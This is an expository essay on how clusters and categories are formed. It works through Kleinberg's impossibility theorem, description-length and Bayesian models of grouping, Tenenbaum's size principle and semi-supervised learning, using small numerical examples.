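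Some traits vary without any gaps, and researchers can then find groups that don't exist. *Clustering without clusters* (von Wegner and Hermann, 2026) examines a practice in brain research. Researchers record electrical activity across the scalp, take snapshots at moments when it is strong, and sort the snapshots into a few typical patterns. For many years they usually used four. They often use K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and always returns K groups. To choose K, some use a "meta-criterion" that combines several measures of quality.

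Von Wegner and Hermann applied the meta-criterion to four simulated systems whose states form a single connected shape with no separate clusters. In every case, the result was between four and eight groups. The centres were also in nearly the same places each time, so stable centres aren't evidence of real clusters either. HDBSCAN, by contrast, found one cluster in each system. It also found one in 125,000 real snapshots from 50 people, where the meta-criterion would give about five groups.

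Von Wegner and Hermann leave open whether the recommended numbers of groups reflect a bias in the criterion. At least the lower limit does, because the version they tested gives a score of zero to any number below four and so could never have recommended one group. Their result is less certain for the real recordings than for the simulations, because the snapshots come from 61 electrodes and density differences are hard to detect in that many dimensions. Failing to find gaps is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. Boundaries that run through dense regions, as they do in the simulations, are a telling sign of false groups.

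The opposite mistake is to split one kind into several, which sometimes happens by accident of sampling. Wiredu-Aidoo notes that methods based on density peaks can break up a long or evenly filled group, because small fluctuations inside it look like separate peaks. These apparent peaks usually move or disappear in a new sample. Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove that their method of pruning the estimated tree removes false branches and keeps the prominent ones.

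Other splits are real features of the density. If the females of a species are much larger than the males, the density of lengths has two peaks, and a bigger sample only makes the dip between them clearer. No method that uses only length can distinguish this case from two species, because both can produce the same density.

### Kleinberg's theorem

All these methods require the user to supply a radius, a bandwidth, a number of groups or some rule for choosing among them. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that there is a limit to how far a method can do without such choices. His theorem covers methods that take a table of the distances between things and return a single set of non-overlapping groups. He considered three requirements for such methods.

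- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible grouping, there is some table of distances for which the method returns it.
- Consistency: if we bring members of the same group closer together, or move members of different groups further apart, the method returns the same groups as before.

No method satisfies all three for two or more things. To see why, suppose one did. By richness, there is a table A of distances between nine animals for which the method puts all nine in one group, and a table B for which it returns three groups. If we divide every distance in B by a large enough number, they all become smaller than the smallest distance in A. By scale invariance, the method still returns three groups for this shrunken table. But we could also get the shrunken table by starting from A and bringing the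 animals closer together. Since they all belong to one group in A, consistency requires the method to return one group for the shrunken table, which contradicts the three groups it returned.

Forbidding the one-group answer doesn't help, because a slightly longer form of the argument works for any grouping and a finer version of it, such as the nine animals in two groups and in three.

Any two of the requirements are compatible, and different rules for stopping single linkage violate different requirements. If we fix the radius at 1.5, the method returns three groups for lengths in centimetres but leaves every animal on its own when the same lengths are in millimetres, which breaks scale invariance. A sensible user would convert the radius too, but then the user is supplying knowledge of the scale. If we always stop at three groups, we break richness.

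Suppose instead we set the radius to a tenth of the largest distance. For the nine animals that is 2.1 cm, which gives three groups. Now move the long animals to 100, 101 and 102 cm. The distances within the groups haven't changed and those to the long group have grown. A consistent method must therefore give the same three groups. But the radius is now 10.1 cm, so the two short groups merge.

This last result doesn't look like a mistake, because a 3 cm gap is small compared with the distance to a group almost a metre away. Many critics of the theorem have concluded that consistency is the requirement to give up or weaken.

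### Scoring the groupings, or keeping the tree

Ackerman and Ben-David (2008), in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, agree that consistency is at fault. It is reasonable to require that tightening the groups not make a grouping worse, but Kleinberg's version also requires that no other grouping become better than it. They therefore apply the requirements to a measure of quality, which scores a proposed grouping on a given set of distances. Consistency then means only that tightening the groups or moving them apart never worsens that grouping's score, even if another grouping's score improves more.

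In this form, the three requirements are compatible. The relative margin is one measure that satisfies them. To compute it, we pick a point from each group as its centre, divide each remaining point's distance to its nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest, and average the results. The score is the smallest average that any choice of centres gives, and lower is better. For the nine animals, the two groups score better than the three, at about 0.141 against about 0.163.

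Ackerman and Ben-David offer other measures that meet the same requirements, but these don't always agree on which grouping is better. Their additive margin uses the difference between the two distances instead of the ratio, and divides the average difference by the typical distance between members of the same group. Higher scores are better, and the three groups score higher, by 5.0 to about 3.8. So the reply shows that people can define good clustering without contradiction, but in more than one way.

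A more recent reply, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026), considers methods that return a tree of groups instead of a single partition. If tightening a group reveals two smaller groups inside it, a tree can include those and keep the original group. The paper proves that tree versions of Kleinberg's requirements are compatible. Infinitely many methods satisfy them, including single linkage if it merges tied groups at the same time.

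These methods can differ a great deal, but they can't disagree about groups that are separated widely enough. The agreement is strongest if we add one more natural requirement, that a method must reproduce the tree exactly whenever the distances already encode one. Every such method must then include any group whose largest internal distance is smaller than the shortest distance from a member to an outsider. Among the nine animals, {1,2,3}, {6,7,8}, {20,21,22} and the group of six short animals all pass this test. The group of six, for example, is 7 cm across and 12 cm from its nearest outsider. All these methods therefore find these four groups, whether we measure in centimetres or in inches. (On a logarithmic scale, {1,2,3} would fail the test.)

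This makes it hard to read Kleinberg's theorem as proof that natural categories are arbitrary. The theorem concerns what a method does across all possible tables of distances, including tables with no clear groups, and it doesn't imply that any particular table is ambiguous. It is also debatable whether good categorization has to meet the theorem's requirements. Richness, for instance, requires that a method be able to produce any of the 21,147 possible groupings of nine animals, but a learner might reasonably refuse to consider some of them.

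The theorem shows that no universal rule can turn distances into a single list of groups while meeting all three requirements. Kuroda and colleagues point out that this also applies to any rule for cutting a tree. A biologist can often avoid the problem by keeping several levels at once, since a robin is also a songbird and a bird. A factory worker with a fixed number of bins has to cut the tree somewhere and needs a reason beyond the distances for choosing where, such as the purpose of the sorting or the extra information needed to describe another group.

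## Choosing among groupings by description length

To cut the tree into a single list of groups, we can compare the possible cuts by how briefly each lets us describe the animals. This applies the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen put forward in 1978. The principle is to choose the model with the smallest description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data given that model.

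A two-part code states the model first and the data second. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents it as a message. Alice first sends a model, which takes L(model) bits, and then uses the model to send the data. The whole message takes

L(model) + log₂(1 / P(data given the model))

bits. The second term is small when the model makes the data probable. In an efficient code, an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10.

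When the task is to form groups, the first part of the message assigns each thing to a group, and the second part describes the things given their groups (*Stochastic complexity of vectors containing cluster structure*, 2026). Adding a third group for the nine animals therefore shortens the message only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

### A code for comparisons

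Pothos and Chater (2002), in *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, used a two-part code to predict how people group unfamiliar things when nobody tells them how many groups to make. The code describes which pairs of things are more alike than which other pairs, rather than the things themselves, so it works equally well for points in a space and for people's similarity ratings.

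With r things there are s = r(r − 1)/2 pairs and s(s − 1)/2 comparisons between pairs. The model assumes that no two pairs are equally similar, so each comparison has two possible answers and takes one bit.

Pothos and Chater define a group so that any two things in it are supposed to be more alike than any two things in different groups. A grouping therefore saves bits by implying the answers to some comparisons, which no longer have to be stated. In an example from *Category learning without labels* (Pothos and Chater, 2001), A and B form a group and C is on its own. This grouping implies that A and B are more alike than A and C, and more alike than B and C. Such implied answers are called constraints. If w pairs lie within groups and b pairs lie across groups, there are u = w × b constraints.

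The full description then has three costs.

1. Stating the grouping. If S(r, n) is the number of ways to divide r things into n groups, this takes log₂ S(r, n) bits, where S(r, n) = Σ (−1)^v (n − v)^r / ((n − v)! v!), summed over v from 0 to n.
2. Correcting the constraints that are wrong. If e of the u constraints are wrong, it takes log₂(u + 1) bits to say how many and log₂(u! / (e!(u − e)!)) bits to say which. The model rejects any grouping with more than half its constraints wrong.
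3. Stating the comparisons that the grouping leaves open, which takes s(s − 1)/2 − u bits.

For the nine lengths there are 36 pairs and therefore 36 × 35/2 = 630 comparisons.

| | No groups | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs within groups | – | 18 | 9 |
| Pairs across groups | – | 18 | 27 |
| Constraints | 0 | 324 | 243 |
| Bits for open comparisons | 630 | 306 | 387 |
| Bits for errors | 0 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
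| Bits for the grouping | 0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Total bits | 630 | 322.3 | 406.5 |

In both groupings, every distance within a group is shorter than every distance across groups, so no constraint is wrong and the bits for errors only say that there are none. The costs of stating the groupings reflect the 255 ways to divide nine things into two groups and the 3,025 ways to divide them into three. (Many of the distances are equal, contrary to the model's assumption, but no distance within a group equals one across groups, so the constraints are unaffected.)

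The shortest description therefore has two groups, a number we didn't have to supply. None of the 21,147 possible groupings has a shorter description. The product w × b is largest when half the 36 pairs lie within groups, which gives 18 × 18 = 324. Only divisions into groups of six and three reach this maximum, and this is the only such division without errors.

Pothos and Chater are not entirely consistent about which smaller terms they count. Their worked example omits the bits that specify the number of errors, while their appendix adds log₂(n + 1) bits for the number of groups. Neither choice affects how the groupings rank here.

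The code can also favor the lower level of the tree. Suppose the nine animals measured 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 21, 22 and 23 cm. Three groups would again take 406.5 bits. If we merged the two groups of shorter animals, at least 31 of the 324 constraints would be wrong, because the merged group is at least as wide as the gap between it and the long animals. Identifying the errors would take at least 144 bits and bring the total to at least 466. If we then made the long animals much longer, the errors would disappear and two groups would again give the shorter description. This switch violates Kleinberg's consistency requirement in much the same way as a radius set to a fraction of the largest distance.

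### Where the code goes wrong

The model is less reliable when there are no groups to find. Suppose the animals measured 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 cm. Separating the five shortest from the four longest would still reduce the description from 630 bits to at most about 522, even if we counted every tie as an error. Pothos and Chater acknowledge that some compression is possible without any clusters, because distances have regularities of their own. For ten points they arranged with little structure, the best grouping saved 181 of 990 bits, compared with 491 for ten points in two clear clusters. They treat the size of the saving as a measure of how obvious a grouping should seem to people. That is reasonable, but a learner still needs a rule for when a saving is too small to count.

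The choice of scale still matters. Multiplying every length by the same number doesn't change which distances are larger, so the code gives the same answer in inches. A logarithmic scale does change which distances are larger. On that scale, leaving the 1 cm animal on its own and grouping the others as {2,3}, {6,7,8} and {20,21,22} takes about 448 bits, while the three original groups take at least 449.5 and the two groups take more than 530.

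A different code can favour a different grouping even on the same scale. Mahon and Lapata (2025), in *K*-Means*, describe the positions of the points instead of comparisons between them. Their description length covers each group's centre, each point's group, and the point's distance from that centre. Their program assumes that points form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around every centre, so the length needed to describe the distance rises with its square.

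For the nine lengths, 6 bits are enough to state a centre to the nearest half centimetre. Three groups then take 18 bits for the centres, 14.3 for the memberships and 4.3 for the distances, a total of about 37. Two groups take 12 bits for the centres, 9 for the memberships and 31.4 for the distances, a total of about 52. These figures omit a constant that is the same for every grouping. Three groups therefore have the shorter description under this code, whereas two groups did under the code for comparisons. If we assumed a standard deviation of 2 cm instead, three groups would take about 33 bits and two groups about 29, so two groups would have the shorter description.

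The fixed standard deviation in Mahon and Lapata's program acts as a bandwidth, and changing the unit of length changes its size relative to the data, though they call the program parameter-free because the user doesn't set anything. They tested it on artificial sets of 1,000 points in up to 50 bell-shaped groups, all with the spread that the program assumes. When the centres were at least 5 standard deviations apart, it found the exact number of groups in 99% of the sets, while the best existing method, HDBSCAN, did so in just under 60%. When the minimum distance was 3 standard deviations, the program was right in 25% of the sets, and when it was 2, in 9%. Few methods could do well at a distance of 2, because two equal bell curves whose centres are 2 standard deviations apart add up to a curve with a single peak.

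### A prior over groupings

In 1990 and 1991, the psychologist John Anderson published a "rational model" of categorization that treats the number of groups as a question of probability. *Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) explains the model as a form of density estimation. The learner represents the density as a mixture of clusters without fixing how many there are. Each possible grouping has a prior probability, which the learner updates according to how well the grouping explains the observed features.

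The prior follows from a rule for adding things one at a time. After N things, the next one joins an existing group of M members with probability

cM / ((1 − c) + cN)

and starts a new group with probability

(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cN).

The coupling probability, c, is the chance, before the learner has seen their features, that any two things belong together. Large groups tend to grow larger, and new groups become rarer as the number of things increases.

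Statisticians discovered the same rule independently and called it the Chinese restaurant process. They imagined a large restaurant where each new customer joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits at an empty one. They write it with a single number α, which equals (1 − c)/c. The chance of joining a group of M is then M/(N + α), and the chance of starting a new one is α/(N + α). Multiplying these chances gives the prior probability of a whole grouping of r things into K groups:

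α^K · (M₁ − 1)! · … · (M_K − 1)! / (α(α + 1) … (α + r − 1)).

The order in which the things arrive makes no difference to this probability. (It could make a difference to the groups that Anderson's original program found, because the program placed each thing as it arrived and never moved it.)

If c is one half, α is 1, and the formula gives these values for particular groupings of the nine animals:

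| Grouping | Prior probability | Equivalent in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All nine together | 1/9 | 3.2 |
| Six short, three long | 1/1,512 | 10.6 |
| Three groups of three | 1/45,360 | 15.5 |
| Nine separate animals | 1/362,880 | 18.5 |

The two groups start out 30 times as probable as the three, so a learner should prefer the three only if they make the observed lengths more than 30 times as probable as the two do. If c is 0.9, the factor is 270. The coupling probability thus penalizes each additional group.

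Pothos and Chater point out that the number of groups in Anderson's model depends on this free parameter, whereas they wanted a model that predicts the number. Their own model has no such parameter, but the number of bits it assigns to each part of a description depends on the coding scheme they chose.

The two approaches also differ in which groupings they treat as simple. In Pothos and Chater's code, every division of nine things into two groups takes 8 bits to state. With α = 1, the restaurant rule gives a division into eight and one a probability of 1/72, but a division into five and four only 1/2,520. Putting each of the nine things in its own group takes 0 bits in Pothos and Chater's code, because there is only one way to form nine groups, while the restaurant rule gives this grouping the lowest probability.

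Dasgupta and Griffiths (2022), in *Clustering and the efficient use of cognitive resources*, give a reason for the restaurant rule's preferences. They measure the complexity of a grouping by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to say which group a randomly chosen member belongs to. The entropy is 0 bits for a single group, 0.92 for the groups of six and three, and 1.58 for the three groups of three. They suppose that a learner has a limited average capacity for storing groupings and otherwise assumes as little as possible. The prior probability of a grouping is then proportional to e^(−kH), where H is its entropy and k is a positive constant. For a reasonably large number of things, this prior leads to approximately the same rule for placing a new thing as the Chinese restaurant process.

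Anderson's prior can be understood as a simplicity prior, although Anderson derived it from the assumption that any two things have the same chance of belonging together. The derivation from limited capacity shows that a preference for low-entropy groupings would also be enough to produce the prior, so a learner might follow it for either reason.

### When the simplest grouping is the most probable

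The connection between bits and probabilities is more general. Students of perception have long argued about whether people see the simplest interpretation of an image or the most likely one. In 1996 Chater argued that the two principles are equivalent under very general assumptions. Bayes' rule says that the probability of a hypothesis given the data is proportional to

P(hypothesis) × P(data given the hypothesis).

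If we take log₂(1/x) of both factors, the product becomes a sum:

log₂(1 / P(hypothesis)) + log₂(1 / P(data given the hypothesis)).

This is a two-part code. The most probable hypothesis has the shortest description if the code uses log₂(1/P) bits for anything with probability P. Conversely, if a code uses L bits for a hypothesis, we can treat 2^(−L) as that hypothesis's prior probability, up to a constant factor.

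This largely reconciles density with simplicity. The density estimate determines the second term, since points in dense regions take fewer bits to describe than points in sparse ones. The first term is the prior. A learner needs it because, if stating a model took no bits, the best description of the nine animals would put an infinitely narrow peak of density on each of them. Someone who estimates density with Anderson's prior will therefore choose the same groups as someone who minimizes description length with the matching code.

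But the equivalence doesn't show that the prior is a good one. *Bayesian confusions surrounding simplicity and likelihood in perceptual organization* (2011) objects that the claim of equivalence confuses subjective probabilities with objective ones. The number 2^(−L) expresses how a learner with a certain code weighs the hypotheses, not how often animals with such lengths really belong to two species. The perception psychologist van der Helm (2020) calls the claim "simply untrue". Feldman (2004), in *Bayes and the Simplicity Principle in Perception*, takes Chater's result more modestly, to mean that the two principles tend to lead to the same decisions in the limit.

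The algebra is sound, so the objection should be to drawing conclusions about the world from the length of a code. In Pothos and Chater's code, describing the nine animals as two groups takes 84 fewer bits than describing them as three. If we read code lengths as probabilities, that difference gives odds of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 1 in favor of two groups, which is absurd for nine measurements.

The odds are so extreme because the code treats the 630 comparisons as independent coin tosses. If A and B are closer than C and D, and C and D are closer than E and F, then A and B must be closer than E and F, but the code still encodes that third fact separately. If we assumed that the 36 distances can be ranked, we could state the whole ranking in log₂(36!) bits, or about 138. With two groups, it would take about 113 bits including the grouping, and with three groups about 123. The two-group description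 is still shorter, but by 10 bits instead of 84. Pothos and Chater mention that the similarities would take less information to specify under such assumptions, and they say that leaving the assumptions out didn't change the best grouping in any of their examples, though it does change how sure a learner should be.

Chater and Vitányi explain in *Simplicity* that, under quite general conditions, a learner who predicts from the shortest code will with high probability converge on largely correct predictions. The shortest code is also the most probable under a "universal prior", which favours whatever a short computer program can produce. This is a strong reason to value simplicity when data are plentiful, but it guarantees very little for a sample of nine.

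### The language of the description

All these lengths depend on which terms the description language treats as primitive. In a language that has "grue" as a primitive, "green" needs a longer description than "grue". A learner that can choose the language after seeing the data can make any grouping look simple.

The usual reply appeals to Kolmogorov complexity. For a universal programming language U, meaning one that can express any computation, the complexity K_U(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

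|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This holds because we can run any program written in V on a machine that runs only U if we first supply an interpreter for V, written in U. This adds the length of the interpreter, which is the same whatever x is. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages Lisp and Python, and concludes that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

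We can list the nine lengths in 45 bits, using 5 bits for each, and a list that short is too short for us to ignore the constant that comes from the choice of language. Kolmogorov supposed that reasonable languages would give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands (*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, 2008). Even on his hopeful estimate, the constant is several times the length of the list and larger than the 84-bit difference between two groups and three. The constant can be arbitrarily large and can have a very great effect on short strings (*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, 2012). For any particular sequence, some machine gives it the lowest possible complexity (*LT^2C^2*, 2013).

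We can estimate how much data it would take to outweigh the constant. Changing the language could lengthen one of two rival descriptions by c bits and shorten the other by c, changing the difference between them by 2c. Suppose c is 300 bits and each additional animal favours the better grouping by a tenth of a bit. The learner would then need more than 6,000 animals before the choice of language was certain not to matter. Scientists sometimes have data on that many animals, but a child learns the word "dog" from fewer.

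The theorem also covers only universal languages and the shortest programs in them, and no general procedure can find those programs. The codes that people use for grouping are much more limited, so the theorem does not apply to them. Chater and Vitányi call this the representation problem. They accept that many specific predictions from simplicity depend on assumptions about how the mind represents things, because the representation affects which regularities a person can detect.

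### Groups that a language cannot describe

The computer scientist Ryszard Michalski made the description language central to forming categories. In conceptual clustering, which he defined in 1980, a program must describe each group as well as list its members. CLUSTER/2, a program he published with Robert Stepp in 1983, evaluates groupings by criteria that include how simple their verbal descriptions are, how well the groups fit the observations and how distinct they are from each other. The user decides how to rank these criteria, and Pothos and Chater consider this suitable for data analysis but too flexible for a theory of the mind.

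Most conceptual clustering programs describe a group by joining features with "and", as in "blue and furry". These descriptions are easy to read, but the programs can miss strong groupings that they can't describe this way.

Suppose the objects in a factory have five yes-or-no features. One kind of object has at least four of them, and the other has at most one. Two objects of the same kind never differ in more than two features, while objects of different kinds always differ in at least three, so a method that links objects differing in at most two features finds both kinds. But if each feature is missing from some objects of the first kind, a description made only with "and" can't require any feature without excluding some members. The only such description that covers the whole kind has no requirements, so it covers the other kind too. A language that includes "at least four of these five"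 can describe the first kind in a few words.

COBWEB, which Douglas Fisher published in 1987, avoids this problem by describing a category with probabilities. If the six combinations in the first kind are equally common, each feature has a probability of 5/6, and these five numbers describe the group quite well. The program arranges its categories in a tree. For each new example, it evaluates adding the example to an existing category, creating a new category, merging two or splitting one.

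MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, revised COBWEB and proposed the new version as a successor to Anderson's model. It chooses whichever of these changes gives the most mutual information between the categories and the features. Mutual information alone would tend to favor giving every distinct example its own category. The program weakens this tendency by starting each category with a small imaginary count for every possible value of each discrete feature, so a category with a single member remains vague. To make a prediction, the program combines categories from several levels of the tree, giving more weight to those that are more informative about the example.

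This language is richer than one based on "and", but it is limited because MacLellan and colleagues, like Anderson, assume that features are independent within each category. Robins form a line when we plot their mass against their volume, and no single category of this kind can describe that line well. Several small categories placed along it would fit much better. With enough robins, a learner using this language could therefore save bits by dividing them into several kinds, even though the density shows one unbroken band.

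## Extending a category to cases not yet seen

The groupings so far cover only animals already caught. To classify new ones, a learner that has chosen a grouping must also choose a boundary, and many boundaries produce the same grouping of the nine animals.

### How many concepts there are

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky uses a textbook example about which days are good for tennis. The sky is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the air is warm or cold, the humidity is normal or high, and the wind is strong or weak. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible kinds of day.

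One learner uses a restricted language in which a concept, for each attribute, either requires a particular value or allows any value. An example is "warm and humid, whatever the sky and the wind". There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 such concepts, plus one that rejects every day, for a total of 109. Another learner accepts any set of days as a concept. Each of the 24 days can be in or out of the set, so this learner has 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts.

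Suppose both learners see three days. Two sunny, warm, humid days, one with strong wind and one with weak, are good for tennis. A rainy, cold, humid day with strong wind is bad. Only six of the 109 concepts fit these examples, ranging from "sunny, warm and humid" to "sunny" alone and "warm" alone. All six exclude every cold day without sun, so the first learner can rule out seven days it has never seen. The other 14 unseen days each fit some of the six concepts but not all.

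The second learner still has 2^21 = 2,097,152 concepts. Each concept that includes a given unseen day has a counterpart that differs only in leaving that day out, so exactly half of the remaining concepts include that day. After seeing a cold, humid, rainy day with strong wind, this learner has no basis for classifying an otherwise identical day with weak wind. Even after 23 days, it has two concepts left, one that includes the last day and one that doesn't.

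Forty yes-or-no attributes give over a trillion possible days, and a learner that allows every concept has to see all of them. Yudkowsky calculates that a learner with the restricted language could need only 64 examples, if each one eliminates half the remaining concepts. That is optimistic if the days arrive at random. For example, if a good day must have ten particular values and all days are equally likely, only one day in 1,024 is good, so the learner may wait a long time to see one.

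The restriction can also exclude the true concept. "Sunny or warm" fits the three days, but the first learner cannot express it. If it is the true concept, two more good days, one sunny and cold and the other cloudy and warm, will eliminate all six of the learner's remaining concepts.

The tennis example also shows that the concepts in a small set need not be simple. If we shuffle the names of the 24 days, the 109 concepts become arbitrary collections of days, yet a learner restricted to them would narrow them down just as quickly. It would do badly only if the true concept were not on its list. Any argument for preferring simple concepts therefore has to show that they are more likely to be true or useful.

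A learner with a soft bias can keep all 16,777,216 concepts but give some more weight than others. If it weighted them all equally, the tie would return, much as weighting all classes equally made every pair of birds equally similar.

### The size principle

The tennis learner sees bad days as well as good ones, but people often have to learn a word from positive examples alone. A concept that includes everything will always fit such examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum studied this problem with a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few accepted numbers, chosen at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

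If a concept h has |h| members and each example is a random draw from them, the probability of n examples is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

when they all belong to h, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among concepts that fit, it favours the smaller ones, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64.

| Concept | Members | Probability of the four examples |
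|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two, from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| The same powers, except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

"Powers of two" beats "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1, although both fit all four examples. After the first example, the ratio was only about 8 to 1. Four random even numbers could all be powers of two, but that is very unlikely.

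This argument relies on density, because each concept spreads the same total probability over its members, so a smaller concept gives each member more. It fails the same way density did before. The gerrymandered set {2, 8, 16, 64}, which only lists the examples, makes them about 5 times as probable as "powers of two" does. Whatever the examples are, no concept makes them more probable than the bare list does, so we need a prior to reject the list.

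A preference for short descriptions is easily enough to favor "powers of two" over the list. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from a hundred, so specifying one takes about 22 bits. The list's advantage in probability is worth only 2.3 bits. "Powers of two" is therefore the better hypothesis in any language where stating it takes fewer than about 19.6 bits, which should be easy in a language with words for arithmetic.

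Without any such preference, the size principle barely helps a learner generalize. If a learner gives every possible set of numbers the same prior probability and averages over all the sets that contain the four examples, each unseen number, whether 32 or 87, has about a 48% chance of belonging to the category.

Tenenbaum's own model leaves out gerrymandered sets. It considers 5,083 concepts, of which 5,050 are unbroken runs such as "16 to 23" and the rest are mathematical properties such as "odd" or "multiple of ten". Each group gets half the prior probability. To judge whether a new number belongs to the category, the model adds up the probabilities of the concepts that contain it.

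Eight people played the game. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9 and 17 somewhat higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they extended the category only 2 or 3 numbers beyond the examples in each direction. The model accounted for about 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a version that used only the smallest fitting concept accounted for 47%.

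These results support the size principle better than they support any particular prior. Tenenbaum based the prior's two groups of concepts on two patterns in people's similarity judgments of the digits 0 to 9, and he left two numbers in the prior adjustable.

The size principle also depends on how the examples are chosen. Suppose the player picks 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program answers "yes" to each. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both predict four yeses with certainty, so the answers don't favor either hypothesis. A learner that applied the size principle here would be treating the player's choice of numbers as evidence about the program's rule.

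### Boundaries through sparse regions

Learners usually encounter many more things than anyone names for them. A child sees plenty of dogs without hearing the word "dog". In machine learning, semi-supervised methods combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, and use the density of examples directly to help place category boundaries.

The textbook *Semi-Supervised Learning* describes the commonly used cluster assumption, which is that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between classes should run through a region of low density, since a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster in two. For instance, a handwritten figure exactly on the boundary between "0" and "1" would look like a very elongated zero, which people seldom write. A class can still consist of several clusters.

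Suppose we learn that the 2 cm animal is venomous and the 21 cm animal is not. If we treat the six short animals as one cluster, the assumption implies that the 7 cm animal is probably venomous. If we treat them as two clusters, it implies nothing about that animal, because nobody has tested any animal in its cluster. So we still have to choose a level of the cluster tree.

How much labelling can density save? Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, gave the learner the best possible conditions by supposing that it knows the density exactly. In their simplest case, the things lie along a line and a single threshold separates members from non-members. A learner that ignores density can put the threshold at the largest known member. To have at most a probability δ of an error rate above ε, it needs no more than

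ln(1/δ) / ε

labelled examples. A learner that knows the density can do better by putting the threshold between the largest known member and the smallest known non-member, with half of the intervening probability on each side. For an error rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, about 3,000 labels are enough for the first learner and about 1,850 for the second. As the learner demands more confidence, the saving approaches one half, and the paper proves that no method can save appreciably more.

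The proof uses the same conversion to ranks that removed the clusters from the nine lengths. The conversion makes the density flat and turns any threshold on the original values into a threshold on the ranks. A learner that knows the density therefore faces the same problem with every smooth density as with a flat one. Even a deep gap in the density doesn't help in the worst case, because the set-up allows the true threshold to fall in the middle of a cluster.

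Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for any class of concepts, knowing the density reduces the number of labelled examples needed by at most a constant factor. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* later reopened the question with a result that points the other way. But in the basic cases, a large reduction requires an assumption linking the labels to the density, and no number of unlabelled examples can confirm that assumption.

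The best boundary between two classes can lie away from the sparsest point, even when the density has a clear dip. Suppose two equally large classes each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If their centres are at 0 and 2, the best threshold is at 1, where the combined density is highest. If the centres are instead at 0 and 4 and the second curve is twice as wide as the first, the combined density has a clear dip at about 2.4. The best threshold is at about 1.7, because many members of the wider class fall below the dip. A learner that cuts at the sparsest point makes about a quarter more errors than necessary. Ben-David and colleagues also constructed a case in which it makes twice as many as necessary.

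Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, reached a more favourable conclusion by assuming the link from the start. In their model, clusters have sharp edges, and the quantity to be predicted varies smoothly within each region these edges mark out but may jump between regions. Their learner treats two points as part of the same region if they are connected by a chain of closely spaced unlabelled points along which the density stays similar. Whether this helps depends on how wide the gap between clusters is compared with the typical spacing of the points.

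| Clusters | Do unlabelled points help? |
|---|---|
| Gap wider than the spacing of the labelled points | No, the labelled points already reveal it |
| Gap narrower than that, but wider than the spacing of the unlabelled points | Yes |
| Gap or overlap narrower than the spacing of the unlabelled points | No, neither sample reveals it |
| Overlap wider than the spacing of the unlabelled points | Yes |

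Density can help a learner with overlapping clusters because the clusters' densities add up where they overlap. The learner can then use the edges of the denser patch to tell where to treat the points separately. Bell curves have no such edges, so this doesn't conflict with the misleading examples above.

The spacing between n points with d features is roughly n^(−1/d) of each feature's range. With two features, the spacing is 0.1 for 100 labelled points and 0.01 for 10,000 unlabelled points, so the unlabelled points help with a wide range of gap sizes. With ten features, the spacings are about 0.63 and 0.40, so the useful range is much smaller.

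For two classes that each dominate their own cluster, Singh and colleagues show that the error can fall exponentially with the number of labels, n, once the learner knows the clusters. Without that knowledge, and with a narrow enough gap, the error falls only like n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features, so halving it with ten features takes about a thousand times as many labels. But the number of unlabelled points must also grow exponentially to obtain the exponential improvement. Their results for predicting a continuous quantity assume that there are far more than n^(2d) unlabelled points. With 100 labels, n^(2d) is 100 million for two features and 10⁴⁰ for ten.

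For a learner that forms categories without a teacher, hidden properties serve as labels. A boundary in the sparse region between bleggs and rubes helps find vanadium only because vanadium correlates with the visible cluster, and it doesn't help find palladium.

### Convex concepts

Gärdenfors proposed that a natural concept must be convex, so if two things belong to it, everything between them does too. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, explain the proposal with his main example, colour. Researchers can build a space of hue, saturation and brightness from people's judgments of which colours look alike. Green is a convex region of that space. If we add time as a dimension, grue is not convex, because its region jumps from green to blue at the date in its definition.

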